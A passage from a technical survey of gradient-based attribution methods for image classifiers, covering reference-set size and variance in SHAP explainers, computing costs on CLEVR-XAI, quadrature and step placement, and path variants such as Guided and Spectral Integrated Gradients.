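The researchers tried sets of 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 1,000 admissions from the training data, with 100 random sets of each size. For every variable and admission, they calculated the variance of the attribution's absolute value over the 100 sets, then summed the variances over all admissions. For age, the sum fell from 153.31 with 100 references to 22.16 with 500 and 11.21 with 1,000. Dividing by the number of admissions and taking the square root gives a typical standard deviation of about 0.11 with 100 references, which is large when the model's output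 is a probability, and about 0.03 with 1,000.

The total variance over all 21 variables fell by a factor of 6.5 between 100 and 500 references, and by a factor of 2 between 500 and 1,000. The V_b/B rule predicts factors of 5 and 2. With 100 repeats, a ratio of two variances is uncertain by roughly 20%, so the totals fit the rule reasonably well. Individual variables fit less well. The rule predicts a factor of 10 between 100 and 1,000 references, but the variance fell by a factor of 5 for heart rate and 23 for sodium. A few unusual patients with very large effects could cause these differences.

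Because the measure uses absolute values, it misses changes of sign. If a variable's attribution is 0.1 with one set and −0.1 with another, the measured variance is zero, even though the variable raises the predicted risk in one explanation and lowers it in the other.

### Why the middle of the ranking changes most

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by the sum of their absolute attributions over all admissions. Summing over many patients does not remove the error from the choice of reference set, because they all share the same references. To measure how much the rankings varied, the researchers split each one into quarters and compared every pair of rankings in two ways.

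The *Jaccard index* measures whether a quarter contains the same variables in both rankings. It is the number of variables in both versions of the quarter divided by the number in either. If a quarter has five variables and one of them changes, the index falls from 1 to 4/6, or 0.67. The *BLEU score*, which comes from machine translation, measures whether the order is the same. Here it is the fourth root of the fraction of neighbouring pairs in one ranking that are also neighbours, in the same order, in the other.

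| Quarter of the ranking | Jaccard, 100 references | Jaccard, 1,000 references | BLEU, 100 references | BLEU, 1,000 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.478 | 0.657 |
| Second | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.269 | 0.476 |
| Third | 0.832 | 0.911 | 0.360 | 0.624 |
| Least important | 0.950 | 0.993 | 0.619 | 0.818 |

The fourth root inflates the BLEU scores. One matching pair out of five gives a score of 0.67, so an average of 0.269 means that at least about 60% of the comparisons had no matching pair in the second quarter. With 100 references, the exact order of the variables in that quarter was close to arbitrary.

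Both measures are higher at the two ends of the ranking than in the middle. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than the moderately important ones. One possible reason is that variables in the middle are closer together in importance, so smaller random errors can make them swap places.

The use of quarters also contributes to the U-shape, because variables can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction but can leave the middle two in either. With 100 references, the Jaccard scores from the top quarter to the bottom fall short of 1 by 0.097, 0.213, 0.168 and 0.050. If variables move only between neighbouring quarters, exchanges across the top border account for a shortfall of about 0.097 and exchanges across the bottom border for about 0.050. This leaves about 0.117 for the middle border, whether calculated from the second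 quarter or the third. The middle border is therefore only slightly less stable than the top one, and the second quarter scores much worse than the first mainly because it has two borders. The bottom of the ranking is more stable than the rest even allowing for this.

Yuan and colleagues recommend using as large a reference set as possible, perhaps even the whole training set. Since DeepExplainer's running time is proportional to the size of the set, they suggest timing a run with 100 references and scaling up to find how large a set is practical. They acknowledge that they tested one dataset and one model and did not determine an optimal size.

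### Convergence on synthetic data

Erion and colleagues tested how many background samples expected gradients needs to converge, so that they could choose a number for their benchmarks. They used synthetic data with 1,000 examples and 60 features, some of them in groups of three with a correlation of 0.99. They first explained all 1,000 examples using 1,000 background samples, then repeated the calculation with fewer samples and measured the average absolute difference from the first result. They judged that the attributions had settled by 100 to 200 samples, and used 200 from then on.

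Each draw took a new reference, so increasing the number of draws also increased the number of references, and the test can't separate the two effects. The test is closer to the table's row for unlimited references, where the variance is (V_b + V_w)/n, than to 200 draws from a fixed set of 50.

The test was also easier than explaining an image classifier because the target was a linear function of the features. If the model learned approximately that function, its gradient hardly changed along the path and V_w was near zero. A convolutional network's gradient can change a lot between two photographs, so V_w may dominate and many more draws may be needed.

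"Settled" is also a weak criterion, because an error proportional to 1/√n falls steeply at first and then looks almost flat, even though going from 200 draws to 800 still halves it. The 1,000-draw result used for comparison also had random error, about 45% as large as the error with 200 draws if its draws were independent.

### Measurements on images

Neither study used images, and no published experiment appears to measure how much the maps vary when GradientExplainer is run repeatedly on a convolutional network. The nearest measurement is in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024), which calculated expected gradients on several image collections, including CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The networks were fully connected, again with hidden layers of 128 and 64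 ReLUs. The experiment computed integrated gradients with 50 steps for each reference and averaged the results, so, like the hospital study, it measures only the error from the choice of reference set.

The study mainly tested whether a carefully chosen reference set is better than a random one. The careful choice was made with *kernel thinning*, an algorithm that picks a small subset whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full data. The size of the subset was about the square root of the number of available images, and each experiment was repeated 33 times. The error was the average absolute difference from the attributions computed with a much larger reference set. Compared with random sets, thinning reduced the error by 35% on the digits, 40% on the clothing and 21% on CIFAR-10. The error also varied less between repeats.

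Baniecki and colleagues report that random sampling needs two to three times as many references to reach the same error. The results for the digits and the clothing agree with this, since by the square-root rule their error reductions of 35% and 40% correspond to factors of about 2.4 and 2.8. The 21% reduction on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a factor of only 1.6, so the benefit there was probably smaller than the general claim suggests.

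Yuan and colleagues mention clustering as another way to choose more representative references. Baniecki and colleagues tested a version that uses the central example of each cluster as a reference. It often gave larger errors than thinning and did not consistently represent the data better than random sampling. A plausible reason is that a simple average gives every cluster the same weight, even if one contains ten times as many images as another.

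Thinning is most useful when each additional reference requires more gradient computations, as it did in these experiments. It is also fast. The researchers reduced ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to 128 in about five to ten seconds, although they did not compute attributions with them. With GradientExplainer, passing thousands of random images is simpler and needs no extra gradient computations.

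*SAM* (2020) examined how seeds and settings affect attribution maps from other methods on convolutional networks. It used SmoothGrad and a method that blurs parts of the image to find the most important region. On a ResNet, the blurring method's maps changed considerably with the width of the blur and the number of search steps, but they were much more stable on a robust version of the network. Because the variation depended on the network as well as the method, a sample count recommended for one network may not suit another.

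### Measuring the variation directly

When no published values of V_b and V_w exist for a network, the practical solution is to repeat the explanation. What changes between repeats matters, because SHAP's `rseed` option fixes the random draws but not the images in the reference set, which the user chooses beforehand.

Repeats with different seeds but the same reference set therefore measure only the error from the draws. In the example with 50 references and 200 draws, their standard deviation would be 0.28. Choosing a new set for each repeat as well would give the full 0.40. The difference between the squares of these values, 0.08, is the variance due to the choice of set. If it exceeds the variance due to the draws, the user needs a larger set; otherwise, the user needs more draws. Twenty repeats are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 16% if the errors are roughly normal.

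The uncertainty for a region, such as an animal's head, is best estimated by adding up its attributions within each repeat and comparing the totals across repeats. Combining the pixels' standard deviations as if their errors were independent can greatly understate the uncertainty, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar errors.

### Stable attributions can be wrong

The variance formula describes how closely an estimate approaches its limit, and that limit depends on the population the references came from. For example, a reference set of 1,000 identical black images has a V_b of zero, because another such set would be the same. With enough draws, the map would be the same every time, but it would still assign zero attribution to the black parts of a killer whale.

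If two populations of reference images give different attributions, drawing more images from each makes both estimates more precise but does not bring them closer together. Choosing a population that suits the question is a separate decision from choosing how many images to draw, as the comparison of references on Inception V4 showed.

More references and draws don't correct errors in the calculation either. With SHAP's PyTorch code for inner layers, in the release described earlier, the attributions converge to values that don't add up to the required difference. The hospital study could not have detected such an error because it compared DeepExplainer's results only with each other.

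### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attributions, though it is not an agreed standard. The right-hand column applies the checklist to GradientExplainer.

| Item | What to state for GradientExplainer |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The network, its training data, the class, and whether the output is a logit or a probability |
| 2. Features and display | Pixels or inner-layer activations, and whether the map shows signed or absolute values |
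| 3. Reference distribution | Where the images came from, how the user chose them, and B |
| 4. Meaning of absence | Blending with a reference image, plus the size of any smoothing noise |
| 5. Path or sampling design | Straight paths, with a random reference and position for each draw |
| 6. Axioms | Completeness only in the limit of many draws, and possibly not at inner layers |
| 7. Approximation | The library and version, n, the seed, and the spread over repeats |
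| 8. Sanity checks | Whether the map changes when the model's weights or the training labels are random |
| 9. Faithfulness or stability | At least one measure of each |
| 10. Known failure modes | For example, blends unlike any training image |

The third item lists the reference distribution and "the number of samples", and the seventh lists the number of samples again. For expected gradients, that phrase could mean B or n, so a report should give both. "200 samples" could mean 200 draws from 50 photographs or one draw from each of 200 photographs, and these two estimates have different errors.

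In one of Sarpong and Commey's worked examples, an integrated gradients map computed with 200 steps differs by less than 1% from one computed with 2,000. The equivalent check for GradientExplainer is to compare the map with one from ten times as many draws. This comparison normally keeps the same reference set, so repeats with new sets are also needed.

The stability measures in the ninth item mostly concern how the map changes when the image being explained is altered slightly. Variation between repeated runs on an unchanged image is a different matter and belongs under the seventh item.

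Reporting the seed lets others reproduce a map but doesn't show that the map is typical. Baniecki and colleagues point out that when random sampling is unstable, researchers can try several seeds and keep the result they like. Reporting the spread over repeats guards against this. A sufficient description might read: "2,000 training images, two chosen at random from each class; 1,000 draws; seed 0; standard deviations from 20 repeats, each with a new reference set and a new seed."

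## The computing cost of an accurate attribution: CLEVR-XAI

CLEVR-XAI is a benchmark for attribution maps in which the pixels that should matter are largely known in advance. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built it from computer-generated pictures of three to ten simple objects, such as cubes and spheres, on a grey surface, with questions about the objects in each picture. To answer a question about the colour of the small metal cube, for example, a network has to find the cube and ignore everything else, so a good map should concentrate on that cube.

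The network combines a four-layer convolutional network for the picture with a recurrent network for the words of the question, and chooses one of 28 answers. It correctly answered 98.2% of the 39,761 questions about a single object. Arras and colleagues explained the logit of the chosen answer.

They computed integrated gradients with three references: a black image, the average training image, and a uniform image with the average value of each colour channel. For each image, they tried 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and then 30,000 steps, stopping once the completeness gap fell below 1% of f(x) − f(x′). They left out images whose gap never fell below this limit. Sundararajan and colleagues had suggested a limit of 5%.

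Arras and colleagues don't report how many steps a typical image needed or how many images they left out. But even at 300 steps each, the correctly answered questions about single objects would take more than 11 million gradients per reference. The criterion may also have removed some images with accurate attributions, because it divides the gap by f(x) − f(x′), which is small when the image's logit is close to the reference's.

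### How the converged maps scored

The benchmark has two scores. *Mass accuracy* is the share of the total attribution that falls on the target object. *Rank accuracy* is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie on the target, where K is the number of pixels the target covers. The target covers 2.6% of the picture on average, so a uniform map would have an average mass accuracy of about 0.026. Both scores need one non-negative number per pixel. For each method, Arras and colleagues chose the best of ten ways to combine the colour channels into that number.

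| Method | Backward passes per map | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 300 to 30,000 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 300 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals at each ReLU | 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM, a coarse map from the last convolutional layer | 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

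Integrated gradients achieved these scores with the uniform average colour as the reference. With a black reference, it scored only 0.27 on both measures. Those maps had to meet the same 1% criterion, so more steps would hardly have improved the scores.

The uniform colour also had an unfair advantage because it is close to the grey of the background. Integrated gradients therefore gives the background little attribution, however the network uses it. This probably explains much of why 97% of the method's attribution fell on objects of some kind. Similarly, Arras and colleagues say that gradient times input would probably have scored higher if they had shifted the pixel values to make the background nearly zero. They also chose each method's settings by its score on these questions, which a user without known answers can't do.

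Layer-wise relevance propagation did better with a single backward pass, which is a good reason to prefer it here when the only question is which object the network used. But the benchmark only measures where the attribution falls, so a map can score well by putting all of it on the correct cube, even if it divides the attribution wrongly among the cube's pixels.

### What one gradient costs

Computing the gradient at one point for one class takes a forward pass and a backward pass, so the time for a map grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. In *DeepCSHAP* (2024), a study of networks that compute with complex numbers, integrated gradients with five points took 22.6 milliseconds on images of digits, while a single gradient took about 5 milliseconds.

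The number of gradients needed is proportional to the number of classes explained. With 200 samples, explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes takes 200,000 gradients per image, while explaining the top two takes 400, plus one forward pass to identify them. A program could share a forward pass among several classes at the same point, but each class would still need its own backward pass. A thousand maps of a 224×224 colour image contain about 150 million numbers, which take up about 600 MB at 32 bits each.

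Batching makes better use of the hardware without changing the number of gradients. With SHAP's default batch size of 50, GradientExplainer processes 200 samples in four batches. Memory limits the batch size, because the backward pass needs activations from the forward pass. In VGG16, the convolutions produce about 13.5 million activations per image, so a batch of 50 needs about 2.7 GB for these alone. A smaller batch uses less memory and produces the same map, but takes longer.

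### How to spend a fixed number of gradients

Suppose the budget is N gradients and new references are free. A program could use N references with one random path position each, as GradientExplainer roughly does, or fewer references with m positions each. The average over m random positions on one reference's path has variance V_b + V_w/m, where V_b is the variance between references and V_w the variance along a path. The budget covers N/m references, so the variance of the final average is

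(V_b + V_w/m) / (N/m) = (mV_b + V_w)/N.

Extra positions on the same path reduce only the V_w part of the variance, and each gradient used on them is one fewer for a new reference. The variance is therefore lowest at m = 1. The results for N = 200 and the earlier made-up values V_b = 4 and V_w = 12 are as follows.

| Positions per reference (m) | References | Variance with random positions | Variance if each path integral were exact |
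|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

With 20 random positions per reference, matching the variance of 0.08 would take 1,150 gradients.

Evenly spaced positions can change the comparison, because their error often shrinks much faster than that of random ones. The last column assumes they make each path integral exact. Even then, m positions per reference beat a single random one only if mV_b is less than V_b + V_w, which here means fewer than four positions. Two or three are unlikely to give an accurate integral for a convolutional network, and averaging over references doesn't remove an error that has the same direction on every path.

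With a single reference, V_b is zero and evenly spaced positions are usually better than random ones. For f = x₁²x₂ with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the exact attribution of x₁ is 2/3. An estimate from 20 random positions has a standard deviation of 0.13, while 20 evenly spaced midpoints give an error of 0.0004.

Another option is to still use a new reference for every gradient but spread the N positions evenly between 0 and 1. If (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely references for the same function, this lowers the variance from 0.29/N to about 0.20/N without extra computation. In the made-up example, if the set contains only 50 images, using each one exactly four times instead of drawing 200 at random lowers the variance around the set's average from 0.08 to 0.06.

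### Where to put the steps

Arras and colleagues used the *midpoint rule*, which divides the path into m equal intervals and evaluates the gradient at the centre of each. If the gradient changes smoothly, the error is proportional to 1/m², compared with 1/m for a sum that uses one end of each interval. If the gradient jumps, as it does when a ReLU switches, both errors shrink only as 1/m, because the midpoint rule can assign up to half an interval to the wrong side of the jump, and the endpoint sum can assign up to a whole interval.

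A program that triples the number of midpoints can keep all its earlier gradients, because the centre of each old interval is also the centre of a new one. Going from 300 steps to 900 therefore takes 600 new gradients, while going from 300 to 1,000 means computing almost all the gradients anew.

*Gauss-Legendre quadrature* chooses both the positions and their weights so that m points give the exact integral of any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. With two points, the positions are about 0.211 and 0.789, with equal weights. In the example above, the derivative for x₁ along the path is 2α², and these two points give its exact integral, 2/3, while two midpoints give 0.625. A ReLU network's gradient changes in jumps, unlike a polynomial, so much of this advantage may disappear. There seems to be no published measurement of how many gradients the rule saves on a convolutional network. In the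 CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, the trapezoidal rule saved 17% to 39% compared with a sum from the left end of each interval.

Another way to compute fewer gradients is to put more of the steps where the gradient changes fastest. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) start from an approximate bound on the error of a left Riemann sum. For an integrand g(α), an interval of width h starting at α adds an error of at most about ½|g′(α)|h². For a given number of steps, the total is smallest when the width is inversely proportional to the square root of |g′|, so the steps should be twice as close together where the gradient changes four times as fast.

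Swain and Singhi estimated |g′| on InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, using 200 images and 128 points on each path. They averaged it over all pixels to find the best positions, then used those positions for every other image. For integrated gradients, |g′| was largest at about α = 0.1, where a photograph first becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. The table shows the completeness gap as a fraction of the required sum, averaged over about 40,000 correctly classified images.

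| Steps | Even spacing | Optimised spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

Swain and Singhi claim a saving of up to fourfold, but that figure is for BlurIG, a variant whose path starts from a blurred copy of the image. For ordinary integrated gradients, 16 optimised steps did slightly worse than 32 evenly spaced ones, so the saving was less than twofold, and by 128 steps it had almost vanished. Finding the optimised positions took 25,600 gradients, so even a saving of 16 gradients on every later image would take 1,600 images to make up for it.

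The average gap at 128 steps was still above 5%. If it kept shrinking at a similar rate, it would reach the 1% of CLEVR-XAI at very roughly 500 to 850 steps.

### Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that is meant to reduce noise with the same amount of computation. The method draws many new references x′ + s(x − x′) from the straight line between an ordinary reference x′ and the input x, where s is a random number between 0 and 1. The attribution is the average of integrated gradients over these new references.

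The average reduces to a single integral. The path from a new reference at s to the input covers only the positions from s to 1, so a position α counts only for references with s below α. If s is uniformly random, that is a fraction α of them, and the attribution becomes

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

This is integrated gradients with each gradient multiplied by its position α on the path. For any other distribution of s, each gradient's weight is the probability that s is below α. A program can evaluate the integral with evenly spaced steps and no random sampling, using the same amount of computation as ordinary integrated gradients. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output along the path, instead of f(x) − f(x′).

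Kamalov and colleagues also prove that the method reduces variance, assuming that each gradient is a smooth signal plus random noise that is independent across positions. Weighting the noise by α multiplies the variance of the attribution by the average of α², which is 1/3. This variance comes from irregular gradients in the model, so it is not the same as GradientExplainer's sampling error.

The reduction in variance is less useful than it sounds, because the weights also shrink the signal. If the gradient is constant, the attribution falls to 1/2 and the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or 0.58, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the signal. Halving every integrated gradients attribution would cut the variance further, to a quarter, without changing the pattern of the map.

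The experiments used three functions of three variables and no neural network. Kamalov and colleagues added independent random noise to the gradients and measured variances between 0.334 and 0.339 times those of integrated gradients. The proof assumes this kind of noise, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show that real networks behave this way.

These weights may be poorly suited to image classifiers. On InceptionV3, the gradients changed fastest at about α = 0.1, where the weight is only 0.1. In the earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with the reference 0 and the input 2, integrated gradients attributes the whole output change of 1 to the feature. The path-sampled version attributes only 0.25, because all the change happens in the first half of the path, where the weights are smaller. It therefore brings back part of the saturation problem that integrated gradients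 was meant to solve.

Kamalov and colleagues correctly describe their method as a special case of expected gradients, but it compares an image with partly faded copies of itself, whereas expected gradients usually compares it with a population of other images. A pixel that is black in both the photograph and the original reference is black in every copy, so it still gets zero attribution. The method's faster convergence is therefore no substitute for averaging over real images.

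### DeepExplainer and KernelExplainer

Among SHAP's other explainers, DeepExplainer needs one modified backward pass for each reference and class. KernelExplainer, which implements Kernel SHAP, needs no gradients. It runs the network on many hybrids of the image and each reference, then estimates the Shapley values by regression. According to *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021), the default number of sampled feature groups is 2d + 2,048 for d features. Treating each colour value of a 224×224 image as a feature would give a default of about 303,000 groups, so users normally divide the image into larger regions. With a 14×14 grid of regions, the default is 2,440.

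| Explainer | One class | All 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| GradientExplainer, 200 samples | 200 gradients | 200,000 gradients |
| DeepExplainer, 100 references | 100 modified gradients | 100,000 modified gradients |
| KernelExplainer, 100 references, 196 regions | 244,000 forward passes | 244,000 forward passes |

KernelExplainer's computation does not grow with the number of classes because each forward pass gives all the outputs. It needs far more computation than GradientExplainer for one class, but about as many network runs for all 1,000. Its map is much coarser, however.

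Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, timed several methods on ResNet-50 with one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, enlarged to 224×224 pixels, and 1,000 from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Converted to seconds per image, the times were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 0.36 |
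| Kernel SHAP, 196 regions | 27 | 65 |

Integrated gradients was about six times as fast as DeepSHAP and 500 to 1,200 times as fast as Kernel SHAP. But Jethani and colleagues ran it with the default settings of another library, tf-explain, without checking whether the integral had converged. An accurate map could easily take several times as long, which would bring the running time close to DeepSHAP's. They did not time GradientExplainer.

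FastSHAP, the paper's own method, trains a second network to predict Shapley values in one forward pass. It took about 0.002 seconds per image, after 12 hours of training for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 hours for Imagenette. With training included, FastSHAP takes less total time than integrated gradients, at the speeds given above, only after roughly 800,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 170,000 for Imagenette. It takes less total time than Kernel SHAP after fewer than 2,000 images.

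Kernel SHAP was also slower on a different kind of model, a convolutional network that feeds its features into a set of decision trees. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that DeepSHAP was about ten times as fast on this model as Kernel SHAP, the next fastest method. That ratio depends heavily on the number of samples Kernel SHAP uses, which was 100,000 here, far more than its default for a digit image.

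### Larger networks cost more without clearer maps

Each gradient takes longer to compute in a larger network, which might be worthwhile if larger networks gave better maps. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested this with nine convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They trained or fine-tuned the networks on two collections of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs, all with masks marking the diseased area or the animal. They then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, a version of expected gradients with added noise, and scored the maps by the rank accuracy from CLEVR-XAI and by a new measure that accounts for the sign of the attributions.

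Ninety statistical tests compared networks of different sizes within each family. The largest network did best in 11 of them. In 31, the scores differed significantly but a smaller network matched or beat the largest, and in the other 48, the scores did not differ significantly. Most of the differences were small. The larger of the two transformers (303 million parameters) took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long to process the test images as the smaller one (86 million).

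For integrated gradients, however, the scores were so low that the test had little chance of detecting an improvement. If pixels were ranked at random, the expected rank accuracy would equal the share of the image that the mask covers. The table compares the integrated gradients scores with this random baseline.

| Images | Average share covered by the mask | Rank accuracy of integrated gradients across the 11 networks |
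|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

All these scores are only slightly better than chance, while integrated gradients reached 0.53 in CLEVR-XAI with a target that covered 2.6% of the picture. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that some networks may rely on cues outside the masks, in which case an accurate map could score low. Their tasks had only two classes, and they converted all the images to greyscale. The study gives no reason to choose a larger network to get better maps, but it doesn't rule out that larger networks help on tasks where the relevant pixels are better known.

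## Noise along the straight path: Guided Integrated Gradients

Integrated gradients often assigns attribution to pixels well outside the object, and numerical error is only one possible reason. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues explain a network's "flower pot" score for a photograph along two paths, showing the attributions accumulated up to α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. On the straight path, all the pixels brighten together, and scattered attributions appear around the pot. On a path that their method adapts to the network, the area around the pot is less noisy at all three positions.

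### Two suspected causes

One suspected cause of the noise is that the network's output varies sharply between nearly identical images, which can make the gradient large at points on the path, mostly in directions the path doesn't take. For one photograph and a black reference, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the output hardly changed after α = 0.3, but the gradient stayed large.

These gradients add almost nothing to the total, but they still affect individual pixels. The output changes along the path at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. This sum can be near zero because positive terms at some pixels cancel negative terms at others. Each pixel's attribution still includes its own term. A pixel's terms could also cancel along the path if the gradient kept changing direction, but gradients at different points on the path tend to be correlated, so the terms often don't cancel.

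The other suspected cause is that interpolated images are unlike anything in the training data. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, argue that gradients are unreliable for such images because the data do not determine how the classifier behaves on them. The two causes may overlap, since the classifier's output could vary sharply where training never constrained it. But the first cause suggests using a path through images with small gradients, while the second suggests using a path through realistic images.

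### The guided path, step by step

Ideally, Kapishnikov and colleagues would choose the path that minimises

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ | ∂f/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dα | dα,

the total size of the contributions along the way, ignoring their signs. Finding it would require knowing the gradient at every possible image, so their algorithm makes the best choice it can at each step:

1. Start at the reference and add up the absolute differences between its pixel values and the photograph's. Call the total D.
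2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
3. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
4. Move these pixels towards their final values until the remaining difference has fallen by D/m, where m is the step count. If they all arrive too early, select more.
5. Credit each pixel with its change multiplied by its gradient.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the image matches the photograph.

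For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁x₂, with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 + x₂ and x₁. They equal 1 and 0 at the reference, so Guided Integrated Gradients moves x₂ first. The derivative with respect to x₂ stays at 0 while x₁ is 0, so x₂ reaches 1 with an attribution of 0. Then x₁ moves with a derivative of 2, and its attribution is the whole output of 2. Integrated gradients would attribute 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂.

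The method needs about as many gradients as integrated gradients, but a program can't compute them in parallel for a single photograph, because each image on the path depends on the previous gradient.

A guided path can also stray far from the straight one, with some pixels at their final values while others are still black. Guided Integrated Gradients limits this by dividing the straight line into K + 1 segments and running the algorithm on each. The path then has to pass through K points on the straight line, called *anchors*. More anchors bring the result closer to integrated gradients.

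### Results with and without anchors

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the method on three ImageNet networks (MobileNet, Inception and ResNet, with about 4,000 images each), a ResNet for Open Images (5,000 photographs), and an Inception network that grades diabetic retinopathy (165 retinal images). They ran the path methods with 200 steps.

Their *region score* is the probability that a random pixel inside the area marked by human annotators ranks above a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Their *reveal score* measures how quickly the network's probability for the class recovers when the network is shown only the highest-ranked regions. The table gives the ImageNet results for Inception. The region scores use a black reference, and the reveal scores average over a black and a white one.

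| Method | Region: ImageNet | Region: Open Images | Region: retina | Reveal: ImageNet | Reveal: Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 | 0.371 | 0.537 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.694 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.516 | 0.634 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 | 0.546 | 0.701 |
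| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 | 0.739 | 0.662 |

The guided path did better than the straight one on natural photographs, but on retinal images it needed anchors. Without them, it scored below an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. The edge detector also beat integrated gradients on Open Images, so a good region score is weak evidence that a map reflects the network.

The reveal score depends on the network, and it was higher when the path stayed closer to the straight line. With 40 anchors it rose to 0.551 on ImageNet and 0.734 on Open Images, whereas the region scores on natural photographs were highest with few anchors or none.

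Simpler changes achieved some of the same improvement. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, as in SmoothGrad, raised the region score on Inception from 0.655 to 0.773, more than the guided path did. Using two random references instead of a black one reduced the guided path's advantage on Open Images from 0.073 to 0.007.

### Which axioms survive

Guided Integrated Gradients still satisfies completeness, implementation invariance and the rule that a feature with no effect gets zero attribution, for the same reasons as on the straight path.

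Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that the guided path preserves symmetry, and their argument is sound. If two features are interchangeable and have the same current value, their derivatives are equal, so the algorithm moves both or neither. This proof doesn't contradict the argument for straight lines, which concerns paths chosen independently of the model. Sarpong and Commey write that the guided path loses symmetry because it depends on the gradients, but they also describe the selection rule backwards, as following the steepest derivative.

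Guided Integrated Gradients does not satisfy linearity, although the paper leaves that question open. For f₁ = x₁ + x₁x₂ the guided attributions are 2 and 0, and for f₂ = 2x₂ they are 0 and 2. For f₁ + f₂ the derivatives at the reference are 1 and 2, so x₁ now moves first and the attributions are 1 and 3 instead of the 2 and 2 that linearity requires. A guided map for the difference between two class scores is therefore not the difference between the two classes' maps.

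### Blurred and spectral paths

*Blur Integrated Gradients* (2020) starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues note in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) that this reduces noise but can lose fine detail. Like a blurred reference, Blur Integrated Gradients also gives little credit to the middle of uniform areas.

In May 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, proposed another path from coarse to fine. For each colour channel, they treat the difference between the photograph and the reference as a grid of numbers. *Singular value decomposition* writes this grid as a sum of patterns σₖuₖvₖᵀ, each of which is a vertical profile uₖ multiplied by a horizontal profile vₖ, with a strength σₖ. In photographs, the strongest patterns usually contain the broad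 layout and the weakest ones fine texture and noise. The path introduces the strong patterns first:

x′ + Σₖ φₖ(α) σₖuₖvₖᵀ.

The weight φₖ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an interval of length ω, starting at α = (1 − ω)(1 − σₖ/σ₁). With the default ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern grows between α = 0 and α = 0.4, a pattern half as strong grows between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest grows between about 0.6 and 1. Setting ω to 1 gives the straight path.

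Since this path doesn't depend on the network, the method still satisfies linearity. Kim and colleagues also prove that if flipping an image never changes the network's output, flipping both the photograph and the reference flips the map. This property is weaker than the original symmetry axiom, which covers any two interchangeable pixels. A curved path like this one can violate that axiom.

Pixels on the spectral path can also go outside the range between their reference and image values. In a 2×2 image with three white pixels and one black, and a black reference, the strongest pattern brightens the black pixel to about 0.4 before the other pattern brings it back to 0. The opposite pixel briefly reaches about 1.16, brighter than white. A black pixel that matches the reference can therefore receive credit, but only because the path takes it through values it has in neither image.

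The main test used three networks on each of three collections: ImageNet, pets and flowers. The score was the insertion score minus the deletion score, a combination that still depended on the replacement values when Picard and colleagues examined it. The spectral path came first in seven of the nine settings. The guided path beat integrated gradients in six. The ImageNet results were:

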